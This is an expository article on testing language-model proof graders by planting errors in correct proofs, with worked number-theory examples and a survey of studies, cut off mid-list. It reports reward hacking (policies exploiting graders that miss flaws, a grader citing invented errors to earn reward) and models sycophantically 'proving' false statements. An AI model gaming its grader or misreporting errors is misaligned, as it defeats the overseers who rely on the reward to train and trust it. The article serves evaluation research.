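# Testing Proof Graders with Deliberately Planted Errors

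## Proof graders and why they need testing

A proof grader is a language model that reads a mathematical problem and a proposed proof and returns a verdict or a mark. Researchers use graders to compare models, to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and to train other models. In training, the mark becomes the reward, so the model learns to write whatever earns high marks. Planted-error testing is one way to find out whether a grader is good enough for this use. A tester puts a known flaw into a correct proof and checks whether the grader detects it.

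### Proofs in ordinary language

A natural-language proof is a mathematical argument in prose and formulas, in which each step must follow from earlier steps, the assumptions of the problem or known theorems. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a small model was trained to write such proofs, includes a problem short enough to serve as an example. For a natural number c, a sequence is defined by a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = d(aₙ) + c, where d(m) is the number of divisors of m. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats in a cycle.

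One proof goes as follows. Every divisor of m other than m itself is at most m/2, so d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1. If some term is at most 2c + 2, the next term is therefore at most (c + 1) + 1 + c, which is 2c + 2 again. The first term is 1, so no term ever exceeds 2c + 2. The sequence therefore takes only finitely many values, and some value must repeat. Each term determines the next, so the sequence cycles once a value repeats.

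Mathematicians can also write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a computer program checks every step. That would remove the need for a grader, but Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, call automatic translation from prose into formal languages brittle. Lean also certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that statement expresses the intended problem. No comparable program exists for prose proofs, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes automatically judging each step of an informal proof as extremely difficult, in part because prose is ambiguous.

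Many mathematical tasks allow a much simpler check, in which a short program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. Ma and colleagues give two reasons why this check fails for proof problems. Many of these problems have no final answer. For example, the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that, for all sufficiently large odd n, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n all exceed a given d. Other problems have a final answer, but it reveals little about the proof. The second problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b for which gcd(aⁿ + b, bⁿ + a) takes the same value for all large n. A solver can guess from small cases that the only such pair is a = b = 1, but nearly all the work is in proving that no other pair qualifies.

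A correct final answer can come with an invalid proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had human judges read the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. Only 59.5% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a valid proof. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose final-answer accuracy was similar, lost only about 8% when its proofs were judged, so final-answer accuracy did not show which model was better at writing proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) list familiar flaws, including circular arguments, a few checked cases in place of a general proof, extra assumptions, and invented theorems that sound plausible. Models seldom point out such flaws themselves. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and the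 model admitted that it could not solve the problem in only 114 of them.

### What a grader receives and returns

Every grader receives the problem and the proposed proof. It may also receive a reference solution (a proof known to be correct), a marking scheme (a list of what earns and loses marks), or both. Ma and colleagues compare graders that get both, either one alone, or neither. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare only graders that get both, the Full setting, with graders that get neither, the Blind setting.

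Qu and colleagues print their marking scheme for the divisor sequence. Seven marks are available:

- One mark for a bound such as d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1.
- Four marks for showing that the sequence stays bounded, two of them for combining the bound with the recurrence.
- Two marks for the cycle: one for the repeated value and one for the remark that each term determines the next.

The scheme also contains zero-credit items and deductions. A proof earns nothing for claiming that the sequence is bounded because d(n) < n. This inequality holds for n > 2, but it implies only that aₙ₊₁ < aₙ + c, which allows the terms to keep growing. A proof that bounds the sequence but never explains why a value must repeat gets at most five marks.

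Language models write these schemes too. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each problem with its reference solutions and asked for a scheme. Their experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. A grader can therefore make mistakes because its scheme is poor. It can also apply a good scheme too literally and deny marks to a valid proof that uses a different approach, which is why Ma and colleagues told their human markers to treat the scheme as a detailed reference and not as a checklist.

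A proof grader returns either a verdict (accept or reject) or a mark. The scale from 0 to 7 comes from the olympiads, and Ma and colleagues prefer it because a verdict alone does not distinguish a nearly complete proof from a hopeless one. Mahdavi and colleagues turn such marks into verdicts by counting 6 and 7 as correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses three values: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Its grader works without a reference solution, since the aim is to judge proofs of problems that nobody has solved yet.

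Most graders also list the errors they claim to have found, and this list can be wrong even when the score is right. Shao and colleagues noticed that a grader trained only to match expert scores could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while citing errors that did not exist. They trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real.

### The grade as a reward

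Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The model in training, called the policy, samples several proofs for the same problem, and the grader scores each one. An update to the policy's parameters then makes the proofs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Over many rounds with different problems, the kinds of proof that score well become more common, and a proof's correctness affects training only through its score.

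QED-Nano is an unusually well documented example. Its policy is a small model, with four billion parameters, that first learned to imitate proofs written by the much larger DeepSeekMath-V2. Qu and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 olympiad-style problems, each with a marking scheme generated by Gemini 3 Pro. The policy sampled 16 proofs per problem, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, marked each from 0 to 7. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each proof by how far its reward lies above or below its group's mean. On ProofBench, a set of 145 competition problems assembled by Ma and colleagues, the policy scored 33.3% after imitation alone and 44.9% after full training. On another benchmark, IMO-ProofBench, its score rose only from 39.5% to 40.0%. Gemini 3 Pro marked the proofs for both benchmarks.

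Qu and colleagues chose a grader by balancing agreement with better markers against speed, because a slow grader slows the whole training run. They considered models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families and discarded the Qwen3 models because they did not apply the marking schemes reliably. They compared the rest on two collections of proofs. One held 438 solutions to 22 problems, marked by human experts. The other held four solutions to each of 60 problems from the training corpus, with Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the reference.

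Their measure of agreement follows the logic of GRPO. They subtracted the grader's average mark on each problem from its mark for each proof, did the same with the reference marks, and took the mean absolute difference between the results. A grader that gives every proof one mark too many rightly gets a perfect score on this measure, because the extra mark cancels out in training. Five different prompts for GPT-OSS-20B gave differences between 1.21 and 1.57 on the human-marked collection, and the prompt that demanded strict adherence to the marking scheme did best. With that prompt, on the 60 training problems, GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort had a difference of 1.19 and GPT-OSS-120B had 1.16, too small a gain to justify using the larger model. Including a reference solution in the prompt made the smaller model slightly worse (1.26), so they left it out.

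This is a sensible way to choose a judge, but an average can hide the fault that matters most in training. Suppose four proofs of one problem deserve marks of 7, 2, 1 and 0. A grader that overlooks the flaw in the second proof gives 7, 7, 1 and 0, and the measure for that problem is 1.875. If the grader does this on one problem in ten and is exact on the rest, its average is about 0.19, far better than the chosen judge's 1.19. A policy that learned to write proofs with that flaw would still get full marks for them.

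Qu and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without getting better at the intended task. An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the finished model's proofs and found no clear evidence of it. However, the team compared the evaluator's marks with those of Gemini 3 Pro, which had graded the benchmarks. The reward had come from GPT-OSS-20B, so the check leaves open whether the policy had learned to exploit that grader.

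### Misses and false alarms

A grader can accept a flawed proof, which is a miss, or reject a correct one, which is a false alarm. Researchers who study reward checkers usually call a miss a false positive and a false alarm a false negative. The more common mistake depends on the type of checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) links misses with language-model judges and false alarms with rule-based programs, which reject correct answers in an unexpected format.

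On a benchmark, accepting a flawed proof (a miss) and rejecting a correct one (a false alarm) both add noise to the score. In training, a false alarm mostly reduces what the policy learns, whereas a miss can train the policy to write more flawed proofs. Suppose a policy writes 16 flawed proofs and a grader that only accepts or rejects lets one through. The group's mean reward is 1/16, the accepted proof's reward is 15/16 above it, and the update makes that proof more likely. Now suppose all 16 proofs are correct and the grader wrongly rejects one. The other 15 are still above the mean, so the update still favours correct proofs, although it makes the rejected one less likely. If only one of the 16 is correct and the grader rejects them all, every reward is equal and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

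Experiments support this asymmetry, with some caveats. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task where a program can compute the true score exactly, and gave them deliberately degraded checkers. Per unit of checker error, over-generous checkers did about 2.3 times as much damage as over-strict ones. Repeat runs confirmed that over-generous checkers did more damage but could not settle how much more, and none of the experiments involved proofs. The paper also cites an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school-level word problems, in which the checker's mistakes were random and false alarms did more harm than misses. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), argues that the difference between random and repeatable mistakes explains much of the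 apparent conflict in the literature. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but a policy can learn to trigger a miss that depends on some feature of its own output. The argument that misses are worse than false alarms therefore applies only to repeatable misses.

### Planting an error, and what it stands in for

To look for errors that a grader repeatedly misses, a tester needs proofs known for certain to be flawed. Human marking can identify flawed proofs, but it is slow and sometimes wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues needed 13 expert judges and four weeks to mark about 5,000 proofs. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each judge errs on about one proof in twenty.

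Another weakness of collections of model-written proofs is that surface patterns can indicate whether a proof is correct. Mahdavi and colleagues demonstrated this on the corpus of Dekoninck and colleagues by training a very small classifier on numerical summaries of the text. It judged 75% of the test proofs correctly, more than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Only 36% of those proofs were correct, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 64%, but the classifier's gain over that baseline came from surface patterns. For instance, models often fail at geometry, and the stronger models in the corpus separated the parts of a proof with a row of dashes.

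A planted error avoids much of this. The tester starts from a correct proof, called the seed proof, and changes one thing. In the proof about the divisor sequence, the tester could delete the bound d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1 and write that the terms stay bounded because d(m) < m for every m above 2. Both the inequality and the conclusion are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the inequality. The original and the altered copy have the same problem, layout and style, so a grader that accepts the first and rejects the second can be relying on very little besides the mathematics. Ospanov and colleagues, who plant errors in olympiad solutions, value the method because it lets them control the type and severity of a mistake, which they can't do with a collection of model-written proofs.

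That control is also the reason for doubt, because the errors a grader has to catch in training come from the policy. Spontaneous errors are flaws a model makes while trying to prove something, without having trained against the grader under test, like those in the wrong proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus*. Policy-found errors are flaws that became common in a policy's proofs because the grader rewarded them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) states that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy samples it and the grader rewards it. A planted error tests whether the grader rewards a flaw, but not whether the policy would sample it.

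Policy-found errors are also hard to recognise from the training record. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rising reward mixes real improvement with growing exploitation of the grader's mistakes, so the reward curve alone cannot separate them. Policy-found errors don't exist until someone trains a policy against the grader, so anyone vetting a grader before then has to use planted and spontaneous errors, which haven't been through the selection that makes policy-found errors dangerous.

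## Ways to corrupt a correct proof

A tester must first decide what kind of error to plant. Deleting a case tests something different from changing a sign, because a grader that redoes every calculation can still miss an absent case. One short proof is enough to show how the main kinds of edit work and what a grader must do to catch them.

The claim is that 5 never divides n² + n + 1 when n is an integer. Suppose that 5 did divide it for some n. Then 5 would also divide four times that number, and

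4(n² + n + 1) = 4n² + 4n + 4 = (2n + 1)² + 3.

(2n + 1)² + 3 would therefore be a multiple of 5, so (2n + 1)² would leave remainder 2 on division by 5. Every integer leaves remainder 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the squares of these numbers are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, which leave remainders 0, 1, 4, 4 and 1. No square leaves remainder 2, so the assumption was false.

### Wrong calculations

The simplest edit puts a mistake into a calculation. Suppose the tester changes (2n + 1)² + 3 to (2n + 1)² − 3. The equation is now false, since at n = 0 the left side is 4 and the right side is −2. If nothing else changes, the next line still gives remainder 2, although the altered equation would give remainder 3. A grader can spot that mismatch without checking any algebra.

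A more careful tester changes the next line too, so the copy argues that (2n + 1)² would leave remainder 3, which is also impossible for a square. Every step after the false equation is valid and the conclusion is true, so a grader finds the flaw only if it expands (2n + 1)² and compares the two sides. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses Lean to help supervise graders of prose proofs, has a class for false algebraic manipulations that could provide a name for this error.

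The conclusion still holds here by luck. With +4 in place of +3, the square would leave remainder 1, as many squares do, and there would be no contradiction. Two edits of the same type that differ by one character can therefore do very different amounts of damage. A grader that must accept or reject should reject both copies, since both contain a false line, but a human marker would probably be much more lenient with the sign error.

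### Missing steps

To delete a case, the tester shortens the list of squares: "The squares of 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 4, so squares leave only 0, 1 or 4." The copy no longer covers integers that leave remainder 3 or 4, and the proof needs them. For example, 2n + 1 is 3 when n = 1, and it is 9, which leaves remainder 4, when n = 4. The calculations and the statement about squares are still correct, but the copy doesn't prove the statement.

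A proof about squares modulo 5 needs to check only the remainders 0, 1 and 2 if it states that m and −m have the same square, because 3 and 4 are the remainders of −2 and −1. If the corrupted copy mentions this symmetry anywhere, the tester has made a harmless corruption, which is an edit meant to break the proof that leaves it valid.

The tester's wording also decides which skill the edit tests. If the copy instead claims that every integer leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 on division by 5, the grader can refute that claim with the number 3 and no longer has to notice that cases are missing.

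Dropping a hypothesis creates a subtler gap. The seed proof assumes that n is an integer, but an altered copy could begin, "Let n be any real number for which n² + n + 1 is an integer." The equation still holds, and (2n + 1)² would still have to leave remainder 2. But the list of squares covers only the squares of integers, and 2n + 1 need not be one. For example, if n = (√17 − 1)/2, then n² + n + 1 is 5 and (2n + 1)² is 17, which leaves remainder 2. To catch the error, a grader has to notice that the list applies only if 2n + 1 is an integer, and that no line of the proof establishes this.

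A marker could reasonably accept the proof even after this edit, though, and call the new opening an overstatement, because the problem asks only about integers and the argument still works for them. Dropping a hypothesis is certain to break a proof only if the argument then fails in a case the problem asks about.

Language models seem to find omissions especially hard to notice. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges read worked solutions and decided whether the answer followed. When a solution lacked a required computational step, judges of every size tested passed it 78–99% of the time. They flagged at most 3.3% of intact solutions. Other solutions contained a plausible supporting fact that the experimenters had invented. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of these but only 4.7% of those with a missing step, although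 the experimenters had expected judges to be more lenient towards invented facts than towards gaps.

The paper qualifies these rates by noting that the judges had to decide whether the answer followed, and it does follow if a reader can infer the deleted step from the rest. A small model also judged 148 of 150 items valid, so its results reveal little about gaps in particular. The 26-billion-parameter judge did not approve everything, however, and it flagged gaps only slightly more often than intact solutions (2.0%).

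A likely cause is silent repair, in which the grader supplies the missing step itself and then accepts the proof. For example, in *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, a solver concluded "controlled" from the facts "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. Similarly, in the proof about n² + n + 1, a grader that knows the symmetry of squares could fill in the missing remainders without saying so.

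### False lemmas and misapplied theorems

A tester can plant a false lemma and keep the reasoning around it valid. For example, the tester can replace the list of squares with the statement "A square that is not divisible by 5 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5." This would imply that (2n + 1)² leaves remainder 0 or 1, never 2, which would prove the claim. But the lemma is false, because 2² = 4 leaves remainder 4.

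The lemma is tempting because it is true for 3, where any square not divisible by 3 leaves remainder 1. The altered copy states the lemma without proof, so there is no calculation to recheck. A grader could object to the missing proof, but olympiad proofs often cite small known facts without proving them. The reliable method is to test the lemma on small numbers. Here 1 satisfies it, but 2 is a counterexample. In a longer proof the smallest counterexample may be much harder to find.

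An altered copy can also reach the same false statement by misapplying a well-known theorem. Fermat's little theorem states that if p is prime and does not divide m, then mᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. The exponent is 2 when p = 3 and 4 when p = 5. The altered copy could cite the theorem to claim that (2n + 1)² leaves remainder 1 on division by 5 unless 5 divides 2n + 1, which wrongly combines the exponent for 3 with the divisor 5. To catch the error, a grader has to recall the theorem exactly or ignore the citation and test the result on numbers as before.

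Researchers disagree on what counts as misapplying a theorem. *LeanPRM* applies the term only to using a lemma where its hypotheses fail. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking advanced proofs, also includes using a theorem without checking its conditions. The difference matters even in this small example, because Fermat's theorem can finish the proof correctly. If (2n + 1)² leaves remainder 2, then its square (2n + 1)⁴ leaves remainder 4, but the theorem requires remainder 1.

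The theorem applies only if 5 does not divide 2n + 1. This condition holds because otherwise (2n + 1)² would leave remainder 0 when divided by 5. If the tester deletes this remark, the copy contains an error by *AdvancedMathBench*'s definition but not by *LeanPRM*'s. A tester who has not chosen a definition beforehand may count a grader's reasonable acceptance of the copy as a miss.

### True statements that do not support the conclusion

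Some edits leave nearly every sentence true. For example, a tester can reverse an implication by writing, "If (2n + 1)² leaves remainder 2 on division by 5, then 5 divides 4(n² + n + 1), and therefore 5 divides n² + n + 1. But no square leaves remainder 2. So 5 never divides n² + n + 1."

Only the final sentence is unjustified. The copy shows that 5 would be a divisor if the remainder were 2, but the proof needs the converse, that 5 can be a divisor only if the remainder is 2. The same form of argument would prove that 6 is odd, since every multiple of 4 is even and 6 is not a multiple of 4. Rechecking each line on its own finds no error and there is no false lemma to refute, so the grader has to check whether each implication runs in the direction the conclusion needs.

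*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) looks for a related error in model-written proofs, the replacement of "A if and only if B" with the easier "A implies B". In its worked example, a grader can easily repair the proof because the equation behind the argument works in both directions. Reversing a step whose converse is false makes a harder planted error, because the grader has no valid way to repair that step.

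A circular step uses the claim in its own proof. The tester deletes the list of squares and writes, "(2n + 1)² cannot leave remainder 2, because 5 would then divide n² + n + 1, which is impossible." The first part of the reason is correct, but "which is impossible" assumes the claim. The circularity is obvious in two lines, but a tester can hide it in a long proof by making an early lemma depend on a later one, or by using an equivalent form of the claim. *AdvancedMathBench* gives an example in which a prover trying to show that a relation is a partial order relies on a property equivalent to the one still to be proved.

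To swap a quantifier, the tester changes "for some" to "for every", or the reverse. The seed proof begins by supposing that 5 divides n² + n + 1 for some n. An altered copy could begin: "Suppose the claim is false, so that 5 divides n² + n + 1 for every n. But for n = 0 the value is 1, a contradiction." This shows only that 5 does not always divide n² + n + 1. The same argument would show that 7 never divides n² + n + 1, but 7 divides it when n = 2.

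To corrupt a proof by swapping a quantifier, the tester has to change more than one word. Replacing only the "some" in the first line of the seed proof with "every" does almost no harm, because the rest of the proof uses a single n and reaches a contradiction whichever n the reader picks. A program that swaps quantifiers at random would produce many such copies and label them all flawed.

### Edits by rule, by model and by expert

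A fixed rule, a language model or a mathematician can carry out the operations above. The choice affects how much control the tester has, how varied the errors are and what traces the editing leaves.

Rules give the most control. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested judges on worked solutions that end in a numerical answer, so their material is not proofs, but the method carries over. A program made every edit, in one of four ways:

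- It replaced one number between 40% and 70% of the way through the solution, skipping any number that appeared in the question or the answer.
- It deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the final answer back on a new line.
- It changed the final answer and nothing else.
- It changed the answer's value everywhere it occurred, so that the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer.

Each wrong number was off by one or two, had two digits swapped, or had one digit changed. The program made 2,880 altered copies of 720 correct solutions, and the team knew exactly how each copy differed from its original.

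The drawback of using a rule is that the program doesn't understand the mathematics. Suppose it changes the 3 in (2n + 1)² + 3 by one or two, giving 1, 2, 4 or 5. The altered equation would then force the square to leave remainder 4, 3, 1 or 0, respectively, when divided by 5. Of these, only 3 is impossible for a square, so the copy with 2 still reaches a contradiction and the other three don't, but the program can't tell which is which. In all four copies the next line still gives remainder 2, so the altered line is also inconsistent with the one after it.

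Deleting the last quarter leaves an even plainer trace, which Taşaltı and colleagues describe as a visible seam. In the worked example, the list of squares would vanish and the conclusion would follow abruptly. A grader could reject such a copy because the text breaks off, without following the argument, and so appear better at mathematics than it is. Rules also offer little variety. Swapping numbers is easy to program, but a plausible false lemma has to fit the subject of the proof, and a circular step has to fit its structure.

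Language models can make more varied edits. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) took proofs from NaturalProofs, a collection of real mathematical proofs, and chose a line at random from each. They prompted a language model to make exactly one change that would leave the line wrong but still mathematically sensible, without altering the numbering or formatting. The edits included turning a closed interval into an open one, "irrational" into "rational", x² into x³, n = m into n > m and a plus sign into a minus sign. They then gave the whole altered proof to the model under test, which had to decide whether the proof was correct and, if not, find the bad line.

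Limiting the edit to one line makes its location certain and changes the style very little. But the editing prompt contained only that line, so the editor had no information about how the rest of the proof used it. Given the equation in the worked example, such an editor could easily change the plus to a minus, which is the edit after which the conclusion still holds. A simple rule could also have made many of the listed changes.

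A model that can see the whole proof can do much more. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) plants errors in proofs written in Lean, where careless edits tend to cause trivial syntax errors. It uses Claude Opus 4.5 instead of fixed rules because telling a meaningful change from a trivial one requires understanding the proof. Some of the flawed proofs include comments that defend the bad step as correct, and others are long and look sophisticated but are wrong. These edits test whether presentation influences the grader's judgement. In the worked example, the tester could keep the false lemma about squares and add that it is a standard fact about remainders.

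A model that plants errors in a proof may leave traces of its own style. *EST-PRM* (2026), a test of graders that score every step of a solution, warns that a grader could learn to recognise corrupted text without finding the mathematical fault. It reports a manual review of 200 corrupted solutions, in which 98% kept the tone and formatting of the original.

That is reassuring about traces that people can see, but it is weaker evidence about patterns that only a statistical model would pick up, such as those that let Mahdavi and colleagues' small classifier judge proofs without using their mathematical content. A stricter check would be to train such a classifier to separate altered copies from their originals. If it did no better than chance, the edits would have left no surface pattern that it could use.

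Human experts can make every kind of edit in the catalogue and adjust the surrounding text to fit. Ospanov and colleagues took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, chose which part of each argument to damage and wrote the error in by hand. An expert knows which steps the rest of the proof depends on. In the problem about digits in base 2n, for example, an error in setting up the base-2n representation undermines most of what follows.

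Planting errors by hand is slow. The team's members wrote all 48 flawed solutions between January and April 2026, so the collection may reflect their own ideas of what a subtle error looks like. To get more, they built a pipeline named TROJAN. A language model is given one human-planted error, plants its own in a new proof, then criticises and revises the result until it passes the critique several rounds in a row. The human example guides the style of the errors, but the same model writes and judges each flaw, so its critique can miss a misunderstanding it had while writing.

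A rule is the best way to make a single edit whose effect the tester wants to isolate, provided somebody reads the corrupted proofs afterwards. Reversed implications, circular steps and false lemmas need an author who understands the whole proof. Today that author is a model if the tester needs hundreds of examples, or an expert if a few dozen are enough.

### Corrupting the statement

These edits damage the proof but leave the claim unchanged. A tester can also change the claim to a false one. Any complete proof of a false statement must contain an error, so the tester only has to be sure that the statement is false, without checking that an edit broke the proof.

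Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, built a set of 504 false statements this way. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with a user's mistaken claim, so they gave the statements to models that write proofs rather than to graders. They started with more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions, recent enough that most models would not have been trained on them. When a problem had no official solution, they used the top-voted one from an online problem-solving forum, after an expert had checked it.

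GPT-5-mini then rewrote each problem, given its correct solution. The prompt required it to change only the final part of the problem, to contradict the known answer, and to avoid statements that a solver could refute quickly. It also could not make the claim weaker, since a weaker claim might be true. One example in the prompt starts from the equation 7ˣ + 13ʸ = 2ᶻ, whose only solution in natural numbers is x = 3, y = 2, z = 9. The rewritten problem is to prove that there are at least two solutions.

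Finally, an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist compared each false version with the original, improved the wording and removed versions that were meaningless or too easy to recognize as false. Of the 504 that remained, 321 came from proof problems and 183 from problems with a final answer. Algebra is slightly underrepresented because many algebra problems are inequalities, and solvers can easily disprove a false inequality by trying numbers.

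Petrov and colleagues noticed three common patterns in the resulting false statements. Some ask for a proof of a wrong value. Others ask for an object that doesn't exist, such as a nonzero function satisfying an equation that only the zero function satisfies. Still others reverse a property. For example, one olympiad problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the false version asks for a proof that it has none. The team contrasts these statements with earlier test sets, which added contradictory conditions to a problem or removed necessary information. Those edits often produced questions with no clear meaning, so a strange answer didn't necessarily show that the model believed anything false.

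The worked example shows why the rule against easy refutations matters. The statement that 7 never divides n² + n + 1 is false, and trying n = 2 is enough to refute it. The statement that 97 never divides n² + n + 1 is also false, but it holds for every n from 0 to 34 and first fails at n = 35, where the value is 1,261, or 13 × 97.

Petrov and colleagues tested ten models. The strongest, GPT-5, claimed to prove the false statement in 29.0% of cases, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so in 70.2%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) extends the idea to research mathematics with BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false claims based on papers from February to April 2026. It reports that current models still often claim to prove false statements.

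*BrokenMath* also contains a small test of grading. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models write four responses to each false statement and then choose the best by judging them in a knockout tournament. This lowered the rate of false proofs by 5.4% for the smaller model and 8.6% for the larger. Both models still gave false proofs far more often than they would have if they had chosen a truthful response whenever one was among the four. They often chose a confident proof of a false statement over a response that pointed out the problem.

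Proofs of false statements give the tester less control than planted errors do. The tester knows that such a proof is wrong but not where, and the model that wrote it chose the type of error. The responses also need sorting before use. Petrov and colleagues found a few that proved the original theorem instead, without saying so. Such a proof may contain no false step, but a grader should still reject it because it doesn't prove the given statement. A grader can also reject any proof of a false statement without reading it, by finding a counterexample. For example, a grader that tries n = 35 can reject every proof that 97 never divides n² + n + 1, even one whose error it would have missed if the claim were true.

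## Making sure the planted flaw is real

Any proof of a false statement must be wrong, but a correct proof edited to introduce an error may still be valid, because the statement is still true and the altered argument may still prove it. A tester who labels the edited proof "flawed" without checking it may therefore be mislabeling a valid proof.

### How a label goes wrong

The proof about the divisor sequence uses the bound d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1 to show that no term exceeds 2c + 2. Suppose a tester changes the 1 in the bound to a 2 and updates the later lines to match. The new bound is weaker but still true. In the edited proof, if a term is at most 2c + 4, the next is at most (c + 2) + 2 + c, which is again 2c + 4. The proof is still correct, with a slightly worse constant, so the edit hasn't introduced an error.

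Changing the 1 to a 0 does break the proof. The bound d(m) ≤ m/2 is false for m = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The altered proof's conclusion that no term exceeds 2c is also false, because the sequence begins 1, 2, 3 when c = 1.

Other edits leave a gap that any reader would fill. If the tester deletes "the first term is 1", the reader can find that fact in the problem. Deleting the remark that each term determines the next is less clear-cut. Qu and colleagues' marking scheme deducts one mark out of seven for the omission, and Mahdavi and colleagues count a score of 6 as correct. A grader that followed both conventions would accept the edited copy, and a tester who had labelled it flawed would record a missed error.

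An edit can also damage a remark that the proof never uses. Suppose the seed proof mentions in passing that d(m) ≤ 2√m, and the tester deletes the 2. The remark is now false, since d(2) = 2 > √2, but the argument works without it. In *AdvancedMathBench*, experts record the first fatal error, which invalidates the proof, and separately record any recoverable errors, local defects that need not invalidate it. A proof counts as fully correct only if it has neither. If a test has only two labels, the tester has to decide beforehand which one such a copy gets.

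In all these cases a good grader looks careless. When the error is real but easy to spot, for instance because it contradicts the next line, even a careless grader can do well. Sometimes the proof even contains wording that points out the flaw. *LeanPRM* takes its flawed proofs from a model's real attempts and excludes every incorrect proof whose failing step contains a phrase such as "unjustified" or "does not follow". This filter removed 55.2% of the incorrect proofs from an earlier generation procedure, but only 2.3% of those from the later one.

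### Equivalent mutants

Software engineers have worked on the same problem for decades. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, puts one small fault in each, such as < in place of ≤, and runs the program's test suite on every copy. The altered copies are called mutants, and a test that fails on a mutant "kills" it. If many mutants survive, the suite is probably weak, provided that the planted faults represent real ones well. In a test of a proof grader, the seed proof corresponds to the program, the corrupted copy to the mutant, and the grader to the test suite.

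Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original program. A loop that counts up from 0 in steps of 1 does the same thing whether it continues while i < 10 or while i ≠ 10, so no test can tell the two versions apart. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that such equivalent mutants make up 4% to 39% of all mutants in real software. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, and checking by hand is slow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) cites a study in which it took 15 minutes per mutant.

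The same paper distinguishes two labelling mistakes, keeping an equivalent mutant and discarding a mutant that some test could have killed. Mutation testers consider the second worse because it may remove an important fault. The same concern applies to proofs, since a filter that discards every edit whose flaw it can't detect leaves only easily detected flaws in the test set.

Mutation testers also have two standards for what counts as a real change. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) explains that under weak mutation testing, a mutant counts if it changes the program's local state. Strong mutation testing also requires the change to propagate. By analogy, the false remark about √m is an error by the weak standard but not by the strong one. The weak standard suits a grader that must check every line, and the strong standard suits one that must decide whether the argument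 proves the theorem.

### What bad labels do to the score

Suppose a tester makes 100 corrupted copies and 10 of them are still valid proofs. A perfect grader accepts those 10, so the tester wrongly counts them as misses and measures a detection rate of 90%.

Bad labels can also reverse a comparison between graders. Suppose another grader misses 5 of the 90 real flaws and wrongly rejects 6 of the 10 valid copies. It rejects 85 + 6 = 91 copies, so it appears to beat the perfect grader, which rejects 90.

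In general, let h be the share of harmless corruptions, D the true detection rate and F the rate at which the grader rejects the harmless copies. The measured rate is

M = (1 − h)D + hF.

The true detection rate is D = (M − hF)/(1 − h), where M is the measured detection rate, h is the fraction of corrupted copies whose planted change is harmless, and F is the rate at which the grader flags those harmless copies. If M is 80%, h is 10% and F is 5%, then D is about 88%. A tester can estimate h by having someone check a sample of the copies. The false alarm rate on untouched proofs gives a first estimate of F, but the grader may flag harmless copies more often because they often read less smoothly than the originals.

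### Checking the edits

Updating the later lines of a proof to match an edit hides the edit better but can also make it harmless, as with the weaker bound on d(m). The tester therefore has to check that the updated copy is still flawed.

Many testers use a second model for this check. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in research papers from eight fields, including mathematics, to test automated reviewers. A program first listed the places where an error could go. Gemini 3 Flash Preview then wrote the edits, and another program discarded those that changed nothing, overlapped with other edits or broke the typesetting. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each original passage with its altered version, looked at related passages from the rest of the paper and answered four questions:

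- Is the altered passage well formed when read in isolation?
- Is there evidence, in the paper or in the passage itself, against which to judge the edit?
- Does the edit contradict that evidence?
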